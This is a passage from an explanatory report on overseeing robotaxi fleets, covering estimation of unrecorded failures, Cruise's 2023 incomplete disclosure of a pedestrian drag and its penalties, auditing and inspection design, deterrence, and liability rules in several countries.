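Police reports and online videos miss some incidents, as San Francisco's 911 calls did. Officers see only what happens where they are on duty, and a video is more likely to spread if it shows something dramatic on a busy street in daylight. A robotaxi that fails to give way on a quiet road at 3 am will probably not appear in any of these sources.

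This can mislead a regulator about where failures happen. Suppose a fleet has 100 failures a month in the city centre and 100 in the suburbs, and outsiders report 40% of those in the centre but only 5% of those in the suburbs. The regulator receives 40 reports from the centre and five from the suburbs, so the centre appears to have eight times as many failures. If the company then fixes every failure in the centre and none in the suburbs, the number of reports will fall by 89%, although the number of failures has only halved.

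A regulator could reduce this bias by putting temporary cameras at randomly chosen roadworks and bus stops, at random hours. Even a few cameras would show how often failures happen where nobody normally reports them.

### Estimating the failures that nobody recorded

If two sources record the same kind of event, a regulator can use the overlap between them to estimate how many events neither recorded. Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

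Suppose a company logs 40 illegal passes of school buses in a city, cameras record 20, and ten appear in both sources. The company has found ten of the cameras' 20 events, or half. If it also found half of all the events, its 40 must come from a total of 80. In general, the estimated total is the company's count times the cameras' count, divided by the number of matches:

40 × 20 ÷ 10 = 80

Together, the two sources recorded 50 different events (40 + 20 − 10), so the estimate implies that another 30 appear in neither. The estimate is imprecise because only 10 events appear in both sources. Even if all the assumptions hold, a 95% interval for the total runs from roughly 50 to 105.

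The most important assumption is that the sources are independent, meaning that an event recorded by the cameras is just as likely as any other to be in the company's log. The number of matches strongly affects the result.

| Matches between 40 company events and 20 camera events | Estimated total | Estimated number seen by neither |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50 | 6 |
| 10 | 80 | 30 |
| 5 | 160 | 105 |

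The same events may be easy for both sources to detect. Suppose that 40 of the 80 passes are obvious and 40 are subtle. The company logs 80% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, and the cameras record 40% and 10%. The company still has 40 events and the cameras 20, but on average they share 13.6, so the estimate falls to 59. A regulator that can tell the two groups apart can correct this by estimating each group separately, which gives 40 obvious passes and 40 subtle ones.

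The bias can also make the estimate too high. This happens if the cameras mostly record daytime events and the company's triggers mostly pick up nighttime ones, because few events will then appear in both sources.

A more serious problem arises when one source informs the other. Austin mailed its violation notices to Waymo, as the vehicles' owner. If the company in the example adds every notice to its log, the log grows from 40 events to 50 and includes all 20 camera events. The estimate becomes 50 × 20 ÷ 20, or 50, which implies that the log is complete even though 30 events are still unrecorded.

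To avoid this, the regulator should count only the events that the company found before anyone else told it. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the information needed for this, including the time and coordinates of each incident and how the company first learned of it. With those details, the agency could match Waymo's events to bus videos and exclude any event that Waymo knew about only from a notice.

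Matching errors can bias the estimate in either direction. If a camera's clock is a few minutes wrong, an analyst may treat one event as two, which reduces the number of matches and raises the estimate. If two vehicles pass the same bus within seconds of each other, the analyst may treat two events as one, which lowers the estimate.

A third source, such as police records, would help the regulator check whether any two sources tend to record the same events. But the estimate cannot include failures that no source could have recorded. Austin's cameras can help show how many school-bus violations Waymo's monitoring misses there, but they provide no information about closed freeway lanes.

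## How can a regulator check that a company's account is complete and true?

Outside witnesses can show that an event happened, but a regulator usually relies on the company for the details. In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise gave several authorities different amounts of information about the same crash. Three weeks later it lost its permission to run driverless vehicles in California.

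### What Cruise showed to whom

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a person hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its automated driving system misclassified the impact as a side collision and responded by pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet.

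Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with the authorities. According to the firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC, an engineer worked out by 3:45 am that the car had probably moved with the pedestrian beneath it. More than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian before Cruise briefed officials that day.

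| Audience | What it saw or heard on 3 October | What Cruise supplied later |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | The full video, over a poor connection, with no mention of the drag | Nothing, because it did not ask for more |
| NHTSA | A video that cut out before the drag | The full video that afternoon; a written account on 3 November |
| California DMV | Disputed: most Cruise staff recalled playing the full video, but the DMV said it ended at the first stop | The full video on 13 October |
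| City transport agency, police and fire department | The full video, several times, over a good connection | Nothing more was needed, as Cruise confirmed the drag when officials asked |
| CPUC | A phone call that left out the drag | The full video on 19 October |
| News media | A clip that left out the drag, and a statement that the car had stopped immediately | A blog post on 24 October |

The omission came to light because some officials had seen more than others. Aaron Peskin, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, told a Forbes reporter about the drag, and on 5 October the reporter asked Cruise about it. Cruise decided not to comment, and Forbes published the story the next day. The DMV said it learned of the drag from another agency.

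On 10 October, the DMV asked for all nine camera views, starting a minute before the car touched the pedestrian. Cruise instead presented a six-view version that left out the low front cameras, which had the clearest view of the impact and of the car pulling over. DMV officials insisted on the original video, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

### Concealment, confusion or faith in a video

Cruise deliberately did not tell the press that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On the morning of 3 October, its senior leaders chose not to correct their public statement, and its press staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately.

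The evidence on whether Cruise meant to hide the drag from regulators is mixed. Before the NHTSA briefing, a Cruise lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", yet nobody raised it in the meeting. According to second-hand accounts, a Cruise employee later said the company was lucky that the DMV had not noticed. But Cruise sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours after the briefing. It also played the video to the city's transport agency, which Cruise staff regarded as an adversary. It would hardly have done that if it had firmly planned to hide the drag from every authority.

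Poor internal communication explains some of the omissions. The paralegal who drafted the first crash report for NHTSA did not know that the car had dragged the pedestrian. A week later, he asked colleagues whether there was any news of the incident or the pedestrian. One replied "unfortunately no", referring to the pedestrian's medical condition, so the paralegal filed a second report saying there were no updates. However, two lawyers who received his first draft had attended the NHTSA briefing, and neither suggested adding the dragging.

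Cruise also had a habit of playing officials a video and waiting for questions. Staff expected the video to "speak for itself", but the drag was visible in only one of its nine panes, the connection kept failing, and some DMV officials may have looked away in shock. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer later could not show which video he had played. A regulator could avoid these problems by requiring the video file before the meeting, with a written account of the vehicle's every movement from first contact to final stop.

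Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Its lawyers had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the lawyers wrote nothing about GM's internal discussions.

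### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless operations on 24 October 2023. It cited the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose the pullover, which had made it harder for the department to judge whether the vehicles were safe. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty because Cruise's first two reports on a crash had left out that its vehicle dragged a pedestrian. Cruise also had to report every 90 days, for two years, on its mileage in each postal district, software updates, known traffic violations and safety benchmarks. Cruise amended four reports on other crashes after reviewing its own records, but the order did not require an outside auditor to repeat that review.

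Federal prosecutors treated Cruise's first crash report as a crime. The company admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and it avoids prosecution if it keeps to the agreement for three years.

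This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent. Prosecutors had further evidence from witnesses and privileged documents, but a company may also admit to an offence in a settlement to avoid a trial. The safest reading is that Cruise accepted legal responsibility for a deliberately incomplete written report, while what each employee at the briefings intended remains uncertain.

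In December 2023, the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise says one of its employees offered to show the video to a CPUC analyst on 3 October, and internal messages support this, but the analyst swore that the employee made no such offer. A CPUC enforcement official swore that he did not receive the video until 19 October, in reply to a formal data request.

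Cruise offered to pay $75,000, but a CPUC judge asked why it should not pay at least $112,500, or $7,500 for each of 15 days. IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response* quotes his finding that Cruise had failed to give "a full account" during those days. According to Claims Journal (2024), Cruise paid the maximum of $112,500 and agreed to send the CPUC its collision reports.

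### Getting the original records

A compulsory data request works best when it is precise. The DMV had specified nine camera views, so its officials could tell at once that a six-view version was incomplete. A request also makes it harder for a company to say it was only waiting to be asked, because a false answer can be an offence. But the regulator has to know what to ask for, and the answer does not prove that the company holds nothing else.

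Inspectors who visit the company can search its records themselves. By 2:23 am on 3 October, Cruise's incident database held photographs from the scene that showed how far the car had moved. An inspector with access to the database that morning could have discovered the drag without the briefing team's help. Inspectors can also copy data from vehicles they choose on the spot, before anyone has time to prepare those records.

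A standard event recorder stores the same measurements in the same format in every vehicle, so an independent laboratory can read it without the company's software. In the Cruise crash, a record of speed alone would have shown the car stopping, moving again at up to about 7 mph, and stopping a second time, but not that a person was underneath. Conventional recorders in American cars mainly record the seconds before an impact and could have missed the second movement. A recorder for driverless vehicles should therefore run until some time after the vehicle's final stop.

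These tools all depend on the records still existing. A duty to keep records makes a missing record a violation in itself, so a company cannot benefit from deleting evidence before a regulator asks for it. The duty cannot show that the records are accurate.

### Detecting changes and gaps

A company can make its logs tamper-evident with a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from a file. Changing any part of the file produces a different code. If each new code is calculated from both the latest record and the previous code, the records form a chain:

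new code = hash(previous code + latest record)

Each vehicle could send its latest code to the regulator every night. If the company later altered, deleted or inserted a record, the chain would no longer produce the code the regulator holds. A typical code is 32 bytes, so the codes for all 4,488 vehicles in Waymo's November 2026 recalls would take up about 144 kilobytes a day, less than an ordinary photograph. The regulator would not have to store any street video.

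This is particularly useful for random audits, because if the company sends the codes before the regulator chooses which trips to review, it cannot edit the records of those trips without detection. But the chain covers only what the vehicle put into it, so it does not show that a sensor was accurate, that the ADS recognised a cone, or that the vehicle logged every trip.

Odometers can help inspectors find missing trips. If an inspector finds that a vehicle has travelled 10,000 miles since the last visit, but its logged trips add up to 9,800, the company has to explain the other 200.

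None of this would have solved the problem at Cruise, where the original video was intact and the company failed to say what it showed.

### Evidence from outsiders and insiders

A regulator can look for missing events by comparing the company's reports with police files, insurance claims and emergency calls. When NHTSA opened its investigation of Cruise on 16 October 2023, it listed four incidents involving pedestrians. Cruise had reported two of them, and the other two had appeared only on social media. The regulator can question the company about such gaps, though they do not prove a breach, because some incidents fall below the reporting threshold.

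Insurance data may miss small claims that a company pays itself. The California State Assembly paper found no clear way for police officers to check that a company had forwarded a notice of noncompliance to the DMV. Police data in California could be more useful if officers sent the DMV their own copy of each notice.

Employees can tell a regulator what the company knew, information that vehicle logs can't provide. If 100 employees know about an omission and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. In practice their decisions are not independent, because they all see how the company treats the first person to complain.

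US law protects vehicle-industry employees who report safety violations, and allows the government to pay them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects if these exceed $1 million. For a $1.5 million penalty like NHTSA's, the reward would be $150,000 to $450,000. This may not compensate someone for losing a career in a small industry, so protection against dismissal matters at least as much as the reward.

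### Auditing the procedures or the driving

An audit of a company's safety process examines whether the company has sensible procedures and follows them. The auditor might check how the company trains remote assistants, who approves a software release, and whether the safety committee reviews serious events. An audit of driving examines what the vehicles did, using trips or events that the auditor selects. A company with sensible procedures could pass the process audit even though its vehicles drove past stopped school buses, if those procedures failed to catch the error.

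Most known outside audits of driverless companies have examined processes, and the companies commissioned them. After its fatal crash in 2018, Uber hired the law firm LeClairRyan to review its safety culture. In 2025, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme and its safety case, the structured argument that its service is safe enough. In January 2026, a Waymo assistant gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin. That error shows why a regulator would also want someone to check a sample of real answers, though it does not discredit the audit.

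The engineering firm Exponent examined what the vehicle did in the Cruise crash, analysed the causes, and supplied much of the detail in the Quinn Emanuel report. Exponent was commissioned to study that one known event, so its work could not show how often Cruise's vehicles made other mistakes.

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in a 2013 study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

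Robotaxi companies could pay into a similar fund, and the regulator could choose the auditors. Driving is harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, so the auditors would need clear definitions of failure, but changing who hires them would cost little.

### How large must a penalty be?

A company that cares only about money will hide an event if the gain from hiding it exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If hiding an event saves $1 million and the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must exceed $20 million to deter the company. If better checks raise the chance to 50%, a penalty above $2 million is enough.

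The daily fines available to regulators can take years to add up to $20 million. At NHTSA's maximum of $27,874 per violation per day, a single violation would have to last almost two years. At $7,500 a day, it would have to last more than seven years.

Cruise's three financial penalties came to about $2.1 million. If the chance of detection were 5%, penalties of that size would deter a company only if it stood to gain less than about $106,000. The actual chance was much higher in this case, because the pedestrian was seriously injured and several agencies had the video. The suspension also cost Cruise far more than the fines did. Fines of this size are a weaker deterrent when an error has no victim and no outside witness, because it is less likely to be detected.

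### Why inspections should be unpredictable

Suppose a regulator can inspect a company in only one week out of 20. If it announces the week, the company can behave well that week and hide events in the other 19. If every week instead has a 5% chance of inspection, a sanction above $20 million deters the company from hiding events in any week. The regulator must make a new draw each week, because a company that knew it would have exactly one visit could start hiding events as soon as the inspectors left.

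Mathematicians developed the inspection game in the 1960s to study this kind of problem in arms control. In a simple version, the company chooses whether to hide something and the regulator chooses whether to inspect. If the company gains $1 million by hiding it and faces a $25 million sanction if inspected, the expected sanction equals the gain when the chance of inspection is 4%, and the company complies if the chance is any higher.

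If an inspection costs $20,000 and catching a hidden failure is worth $400,000 to the public, inspecting is worthwhile only when the company hides failures more than 5% of the time. A regulator that decided week by week would stop inspecting a company that always complied, and the company could then start hiding failures. In equilibrium, there is a 4% chance that the regulator inspects and a 5% chance that the company hides a failure.

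Doubling the sanction in this version halves the inspection rate to 2% but leaves the rate of hiding at 5%, because the regulator inspects less as the penalty rises. The regulator can avoid this by publicly committing to an inspection rate slightly above 4% and keeping to it even after years of finding nothing. This requires a protected budget, since a legislature may see clean inspections as a waste of money.

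The game assumes that every inspection finds what the company has hidden. If inspections succeed only half the time, a 5% chance of inspection gives a 2.5% chance of detection, and the sanction needed to offset a $1 million gain rises to $40 million. The company must also believe that the regulator will impose the penalty. The DMV's new power to impose smaller restrictions gives it a more credible threat than suspension alone, because it can use them for less serious failures.

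The game also treats a company as one person who knows everything and calculates the odds. The Cruise paralegal was not weighing a penalty against a gain when he omitted the dragging of the pedestrian from the report, and a larger fine would not have made him aware of it. He might have learned of it if a rule had required an engineer who had studied the crash to sign the report.

### Would harsh penalties discourage candour?

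Companies that fear punishment may investigate less thoroughly, write less down and let lawyers decide what regulators hear. Cruise showed some of this defensiveness. When NHTSA said it would open an investigation, Cruise staff prepared a complaint that such investigations were "punitive" and harmed the company's reputation.

Aviation offers some evidence that protection from punishment encourages reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after similarly misunderstanding their clearance to descend. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

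The US aviation authority then set up a confidential reporting system. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the system since 1976 and removes names from the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Denmark passed a law in 2001 to protect aviation staff who report their mistakes. According to Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year under the law, up from about 15 a year before it. The increase shows that fear had suppressed reports, but it does not by itself show that flying became safer.

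These schemes protect individuals, who may know about a mistake that no instrument recorded. A robotaxi company already has the vehicle's data, and it has a commercial reason to keep bad news private. The aviation evidence therefore makes a stronger case for protecting a remote assistant who admits giving a wrong answer than for leniency towards the company.

A regulator has reason to treat an honestly reported failure differently from a hidden one, because any penalty for the failure itself increases what a company can save by hiding it. If a hidden failure has a 5% chance of being detected, every extra dollar that a company must pay after an honest report adds $20 to the sanction needed to deter concealment. A regulator should therefore keep fines low for failures that a company reports promptly and in full, and reserve heavy fines for omissions.

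The regulator cannot offer the same leniency with safety restrictions. If vehicles are driving into closed lanes, they have to leave the freeway even if the company reported the problem within the hour. Such a restriction may cost the company far more than any fine, so it still has a reason to stay silent. The regulator can counter that only by making detection more likely or by punishing concealment more heavily.

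## Who answers for an action that nobody watched?

A penalty for concealment works only if somebody at the company knows what happened, and after an undetected error, often nobody does. People who ask who is responsible may want an explanation, a correction, compensation for a victim or a punishment, and each requires different evidence.

Engineers must know that a fault exists to correct it, but they do not need a record of every time it occurred. When Waymo traced its 2025 school-bus violations to a software release, it applied the fix to every vehicle, including any whose violations nobody had recorded.

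An analyst can reconstruct and explain an action weeks later, even if nobody watched it live, but only if there is a record of it. If the vehicle has overwritten the images, the company may still be able to explain how its software usually behaves, but not what it did on that trip.

A claim for compensation starts with a person who has been harmed and usually knows that something happened, even if they don't know why. Punishment generally requires the most evidence, because a court has to know who did what and, for serious crimes, what that person knew or intended.

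| Aim | What somebody must know | Must anyone have observed the action at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the cause | That this kind of failure happens | No |
| Explain the action | What the vehicle detected and did | No, if a good record survives |
| Compensate a victim | That the vehicle caused the harm | Usually the victim did, but other evidence can be enough |
| Punish someone | Who committed the violation, and often with what knowledge | Often, unless a camera or log proves it |

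### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can act in ways for which nobody is responsible. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. A learning system develops some of its behaviour from data, so neither its programmers nor its operator can fully predict what it will do, and for some actions nobody meets this condition. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

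This argument is weaker for a fleet than for a single machine. A company that knows how often its vehicles make a certain error can predict roughly how many trips will go wrong, though not which ones. It chose to run the service at that error rate, and it can change the software, the routes or the number of vehicles.

Sven Nyholm made a related reply in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), arguing that an automated car works in a partnership with people who set the goals, supervise the car and can change how it behaves, so responsibility belongs mainly to them. Others argue that a company that keeps the fares from successful trips should also pay for the failures. That is a good reason to make the company pay, but it does not show that any of its employees deserves blame.

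A gap can remain over punishment. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argued that people want to punish a wrongdoer after a serious harm, but a robot is not a fitting target and its makers may have done nothing to deserve punishment. He warned that the public might then look for a scapegoat. Matthias's gap is therefore real in some cases, but it need not prevent a company from explaining an error, correcting it or compensating a victim.

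### When is it fair to blame a supervisor?

When an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the person nearest to the machine, even if they had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Public accounts emphasised the pilots' errors more than the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

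Uber's safety driver in Tempe is a less clear example, because she could have braked but was looking at her phone. Her negligence does not excuse Uber's poor supervision, since more than one party can be to blame for the same crash.

Before blaming a remote assistant, an investigator should establish at least the following:

- The assistant received a request or warning.
- The screen showed the facts that mattered, clearly enough to judge them.
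- The assistant had time to understand the scene and had training for that kind of decision.
- The assistant could do something that would have prevented the error, such as stopping the vehicle or answering "I can't tell".

In January 2026, an assistant in Michigan gave a Waymo vehicle the wrong answer about a school bus. That assistant clearly meets the first condition. If the video showed the flashing lights and the assistant had time to look, the mistake was the assistant's own. If the video was poor, or managers were pressing for faster answers, much of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job.

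When a vehicle makes an error without sending a request, its remote assistants meet none of these conditions, and it would be unfair to blame them. The managers who chose the triggers, the staffing and the date of the software release may still be to blame. Even if nobody watched the error, emails, test results and minutes of meetings can show what those managers knew when they made their choices.

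### Who pays the victim?

In the United States, an injured person can sue for negligence or under product liability law. In a negligence case, that person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. A product liability case concerns the vehicle itself, which may have a defective design even if its engineers were careful. State law governs both claims, so the tests vary by state.

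A company like Waymo develops the automated driving system (ADS) and runs the fleet, so a victim knows whom to sue, but this may become harder. In Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith described a future in which one company develops the ADS, another installs it and a third buys the vehicles. California at least requires permit applicants to show through insurance, self-insurance or a bond that they can pay damages, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling.

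In Britain, victims can be compensated before anyone establishes who was at fault. Under a 2018 law, the insurer of an automated vehicle pays the victim of an accident that the vehicle caused while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the developer or manufacturer, responsible for how the vehicle drives. For journeys with nobody on board who could take control, a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" has further duties, such as dealing with breakdowns. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold certain safety information or give false information.

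In Germany, the vehicle's holder (roughly, the person or company that keeps it and pays for its use) is liable for injury and damage from its operation, even without fault. For autonomous driving, the limit is €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defective product, and the technical supervisor for personal negligence, but the holder's insurance must cover the supervisor. This makes it less likely that one employee will carry the cost. Poland, which has allowed road tests since June 2026 but still requires a driver, also places liability for damage on the vehicle's holder, according to GeekWeek's *Zmiana przepisów. Co się dzieje, gdy samochody autonomiczne łamią prawo?*

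In Japan, whoever operates a vehicle for their own benefit must compensate an injured person unless they can prove that they and the driver took due care, that the victim or a third party was at fault, and that the vehicle had no defect. China has no complete national liability law for driverless vehicles. Under Shenzhen's 2022 regulations, the owner or manager of a fully driverless vehicle must pay when the vehicle is at fault, but can recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the accident.

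### Legal substitutes for observation

Several of these laws reduce how much a victim has to find out about the company's conduct. Strict liability makes the company pay for harm that its vehicle causes, even if nobody can prove carelessness. This can also encourage the company to correct errors. Suppose a $2 million software improvement would prevent 50 injuries costing $50,000 each, or $2.5 million in total. Under strict liability, the company saves money by making the improvement. If it had to pay only when victims proved negligence, and half of them could, the improvement would reduce its payouts by only $1.25 million, so it might decide against it.

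One objection is that strict liability can put a safer service at a disadvantage. Suppose human drivers cause four injuries per million miles and pay for the two in which somebody proves negligence. A robotaxi fleet that causes three and pays for all of them has higher costs, even though it hurts fewer people. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin similarly warned in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015) that too much liability could discourage manufacturers from developing cars that save lives. Germany avoids the imbalance by making the holders of ordinary cars strictly liable too.

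Under a reversed burden of proof, the company can still escape liability, but it has to produce the evidence. California has applied a version of this since *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 case about a construction loader. Once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker can be liable unless it proves that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. This is fair when only the company has the logs and test results. But a careful company may be unable to prove exactly why a complex system acted as it did, and may settle weak claims to avoid an expensive trial. The rule also gives companies a reason to film more of the street and keep the recordings for longer.

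An adverse inference goes further by letting a court assume that a recording the company should have kept, but did not, would have helped the other side. A missing recording is weaker evidence of fault when recordings often disappear for innocent reasons. Suppose the company has a 50% chance of being at fault and deliberately deletes a fifth of the recordings that show it at fault. A missing recording raises the probability of fault to 92% if the company accidentally loses only 2% of all recordings, but only to 53% if routine overwriting removes 60% of them.

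A duty to retain data therefore makes the inference from missing data both fairer and stronger. Without such a duty, US companies generally have to preserve evidence only once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. In federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic data were unfavourable only if the judge finds that the company intended to deprive the other side of them. A company that never noticed an event and overwrote the recording on schedule would not have had that intent.

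The European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, is more favourable to victims. If a company refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to disprove this. Courts may also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that a defect is likely. This could lead a court to treat complexity itself as evidence of a defect. Like all the compensation rules above, the directive applies only if somebody has suffered harm.

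### California's ticket without a fine

A traffic ticket normally requires a driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo vehicle after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to cite. State law at the time assigned moving violations to a licensed person, as a DMV spokesman explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, the rules' term for the company that holds the permit.

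Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who observes an alleged violation can tell the vehicle's remote staff that a notice is coming, then leave it in the vehicle or hand it to a company representative at the scene. If the officer has not stopped the vehicle, the notice goes to the company's address. The notice must identify the vehicle, the violation, the time and the place, and confirm that the automated driving system was engaged.

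The company has 72 hours from receiving the notice to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer requests a priority review because the driving appeared to put others at risk. The deadline is less strict than it looks, because a notice left in an empty vehicle may travel around the city before an employee finds it. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a Waymo vehicle driving through San Francisco with a parking ticket still on its windscreen. If officers also sent the company an electronic copy, it would be clear when the period began.

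The notice carries no fixed fine and no licence points, whereas a parking ticket costs the company money. According to Maxwell, Waymo was fined $957,008 for parking in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) gives 8,309 tickets for almost the same period, so the average fine was about $115. A robotaxi that parks in a bicycle lane can therefore cost its company more in direct penalties than one that runs a red light.

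Adding a fine of a few hundred dollars would make little difference. If police saw one violation in 1,000 and the fine were $500, the company would pay an average of 50 cents per violation. The safety researcher Phil Koopman said in Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) that such fines mean little to a large technology company, but that a record of violations would help the DMV act on patterns. In Popular Science, Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, compared the system to a power plant's pollution permit, which the authorities can suspend after repeated breaches.

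Nobody outside the DMV can yet judge how well this works, because the department does not appear to have published how many notices officers have issued since July. Even a total would be hard to interpret, because a city with many traffic officers will produce more notices than one with few, and an officer may not bother to write a notice that carries no fine. The DMV should publish the number of notices for each company, city and type of violation, along with the miles each company drove in each city.

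*Calif. AV Notices Reshape Crash Data Preservation, Discovery* (Garcia, 2026) suggests that the notices could also quickly affect how companies respond to crashes and to requests for evidence in civil cases. A company that has received a notice can hardly claim that it did not know about the alleged violation, so it would have a harder time defending routine deletion of the recording.

### From a notice to a smaller fleet

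A notice carries no fine, but the DMV says it may restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit if the company cannot remedy the problem behind the notice, Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. The department has not said how many notices would lead to a restriction. According to Inside Global Tech, it can also send a company a "Preliminary Information Notice" demanding information about traffic violations or risky behaviour, so it does not have to wait for a police officer to witness an incident.

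A restriction can cost a company far more than a ticket. Waymo vehicles averaged 133 rides each per week in February 2026, so taking 100 of them off the road would remove about 13,300 rides a week. If the average fare were $20, the company would lose $266,000 a week in fares, more than 2,300 times the average parking fine.

The restriction should match the failure. If vehicles are illegally passing school buses, halving the fleet roughly halves the number of illegal passes, but each remaining vehicle is as likely to make one as before. Keeping the vehicles off the road when school buses run removes most of the danger and leaves the evening service intact. A smaller fleet is more useful when a power cut leaves vehicles blocking streets, because fewer of them need help from the same remote staff. The freeway restriction of November 2026 likewise applied to the type of road where the failure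 occurred.

Graded powers also let the DMV act earlier. Before the new rules, it had taken action against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise, according to the California State Assembly paper. A regulator that can only close a whole service may wait until the evidence is overwhelming, but one that can limit service in a single district can act on weaker evidence and lift the limit when the company submits data showing it has solved the problem.

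The case against these powers is that they leave a lot to the department's judgement. The DMV can revoke a permit if a service poses an "unreasonable risk", but Inside Global Tech notes that the rules do not define the term. The DMV could treat two companies with the same failure rate differently, and passengers lose a service before anyone has proved a violation in court. Published criteria and written reasons for each restriction would make unfair decisions easier to challenge.

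ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported that a supervisor was advocating city legislation to fine companies whose vehicles interfere with emergency operations. Firefighters usually notice a vehicle in their way, so a fine could work better here than for errors that nobody sees.

### One unseen pass, five legal systems

Suppose at 3 am an empty robotaxi crosses a solid centre line to overtake another empty robotaxi just before a bend. Nothing is coming the other way. The overtaking car brakes normally, sets off no trigger and finishes its trip. The manoeuvre is illegal and dangerous but harms nobody.

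Strict liability and reversed burdens of proof do not help, because there is no victim to make a claim. The table shows whether the rules in each place would reveal the pass, and who would answer for it if somebody later found the recording.

| Place | Would the rules reveal or preserve it? | Who would answer if somebody found it? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not, because no officer saw it and no crash or immobilisation followed | The permit holder, through DMV questions and possible restrictions |
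| Great Britain, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | Depends on detailed data rules that the government has not finished | The authorised self-driving entity, which could face an order to improve, a fine or the loss of its authorisation |
| Germany | Probably not, because the duty to store data covers events such as near-accidents and unplanned lane changes, and the ADS planned this one | The holder or manufacturer, if the pass revealed a breach of its duties |
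| Japan | Only if the operator's own records captured it and somebody checked them | The permit holder, to which the local public safety commission can give instructions or a suspension |
| Shenzhen | Perhaps, if the live position data are precise enough to show the vehicle crossing the line | The owner or manager, whom the traffic police can penalise without adding licence points |

In all five places, a company or organisation would answer for the pass, and no remote assistant would have to take the blame for a vehicle they were not watching. But none of the systems guarantees that anyone would find the recording.

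The result changes if the pass is one of many. Suppose a random audit finds several similar passes and the regulator estimates that the fleet makes 50 a week. No court could convict the company of 50 specific offences when nobody knows where or when most of them happened. But a licensing authority can require a correction and restrict the fleet because the estimated rate is too high, without proving each offence, so the company answers for the unseen passes as part of that rate.

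### Does a regulator answer for what it missed?

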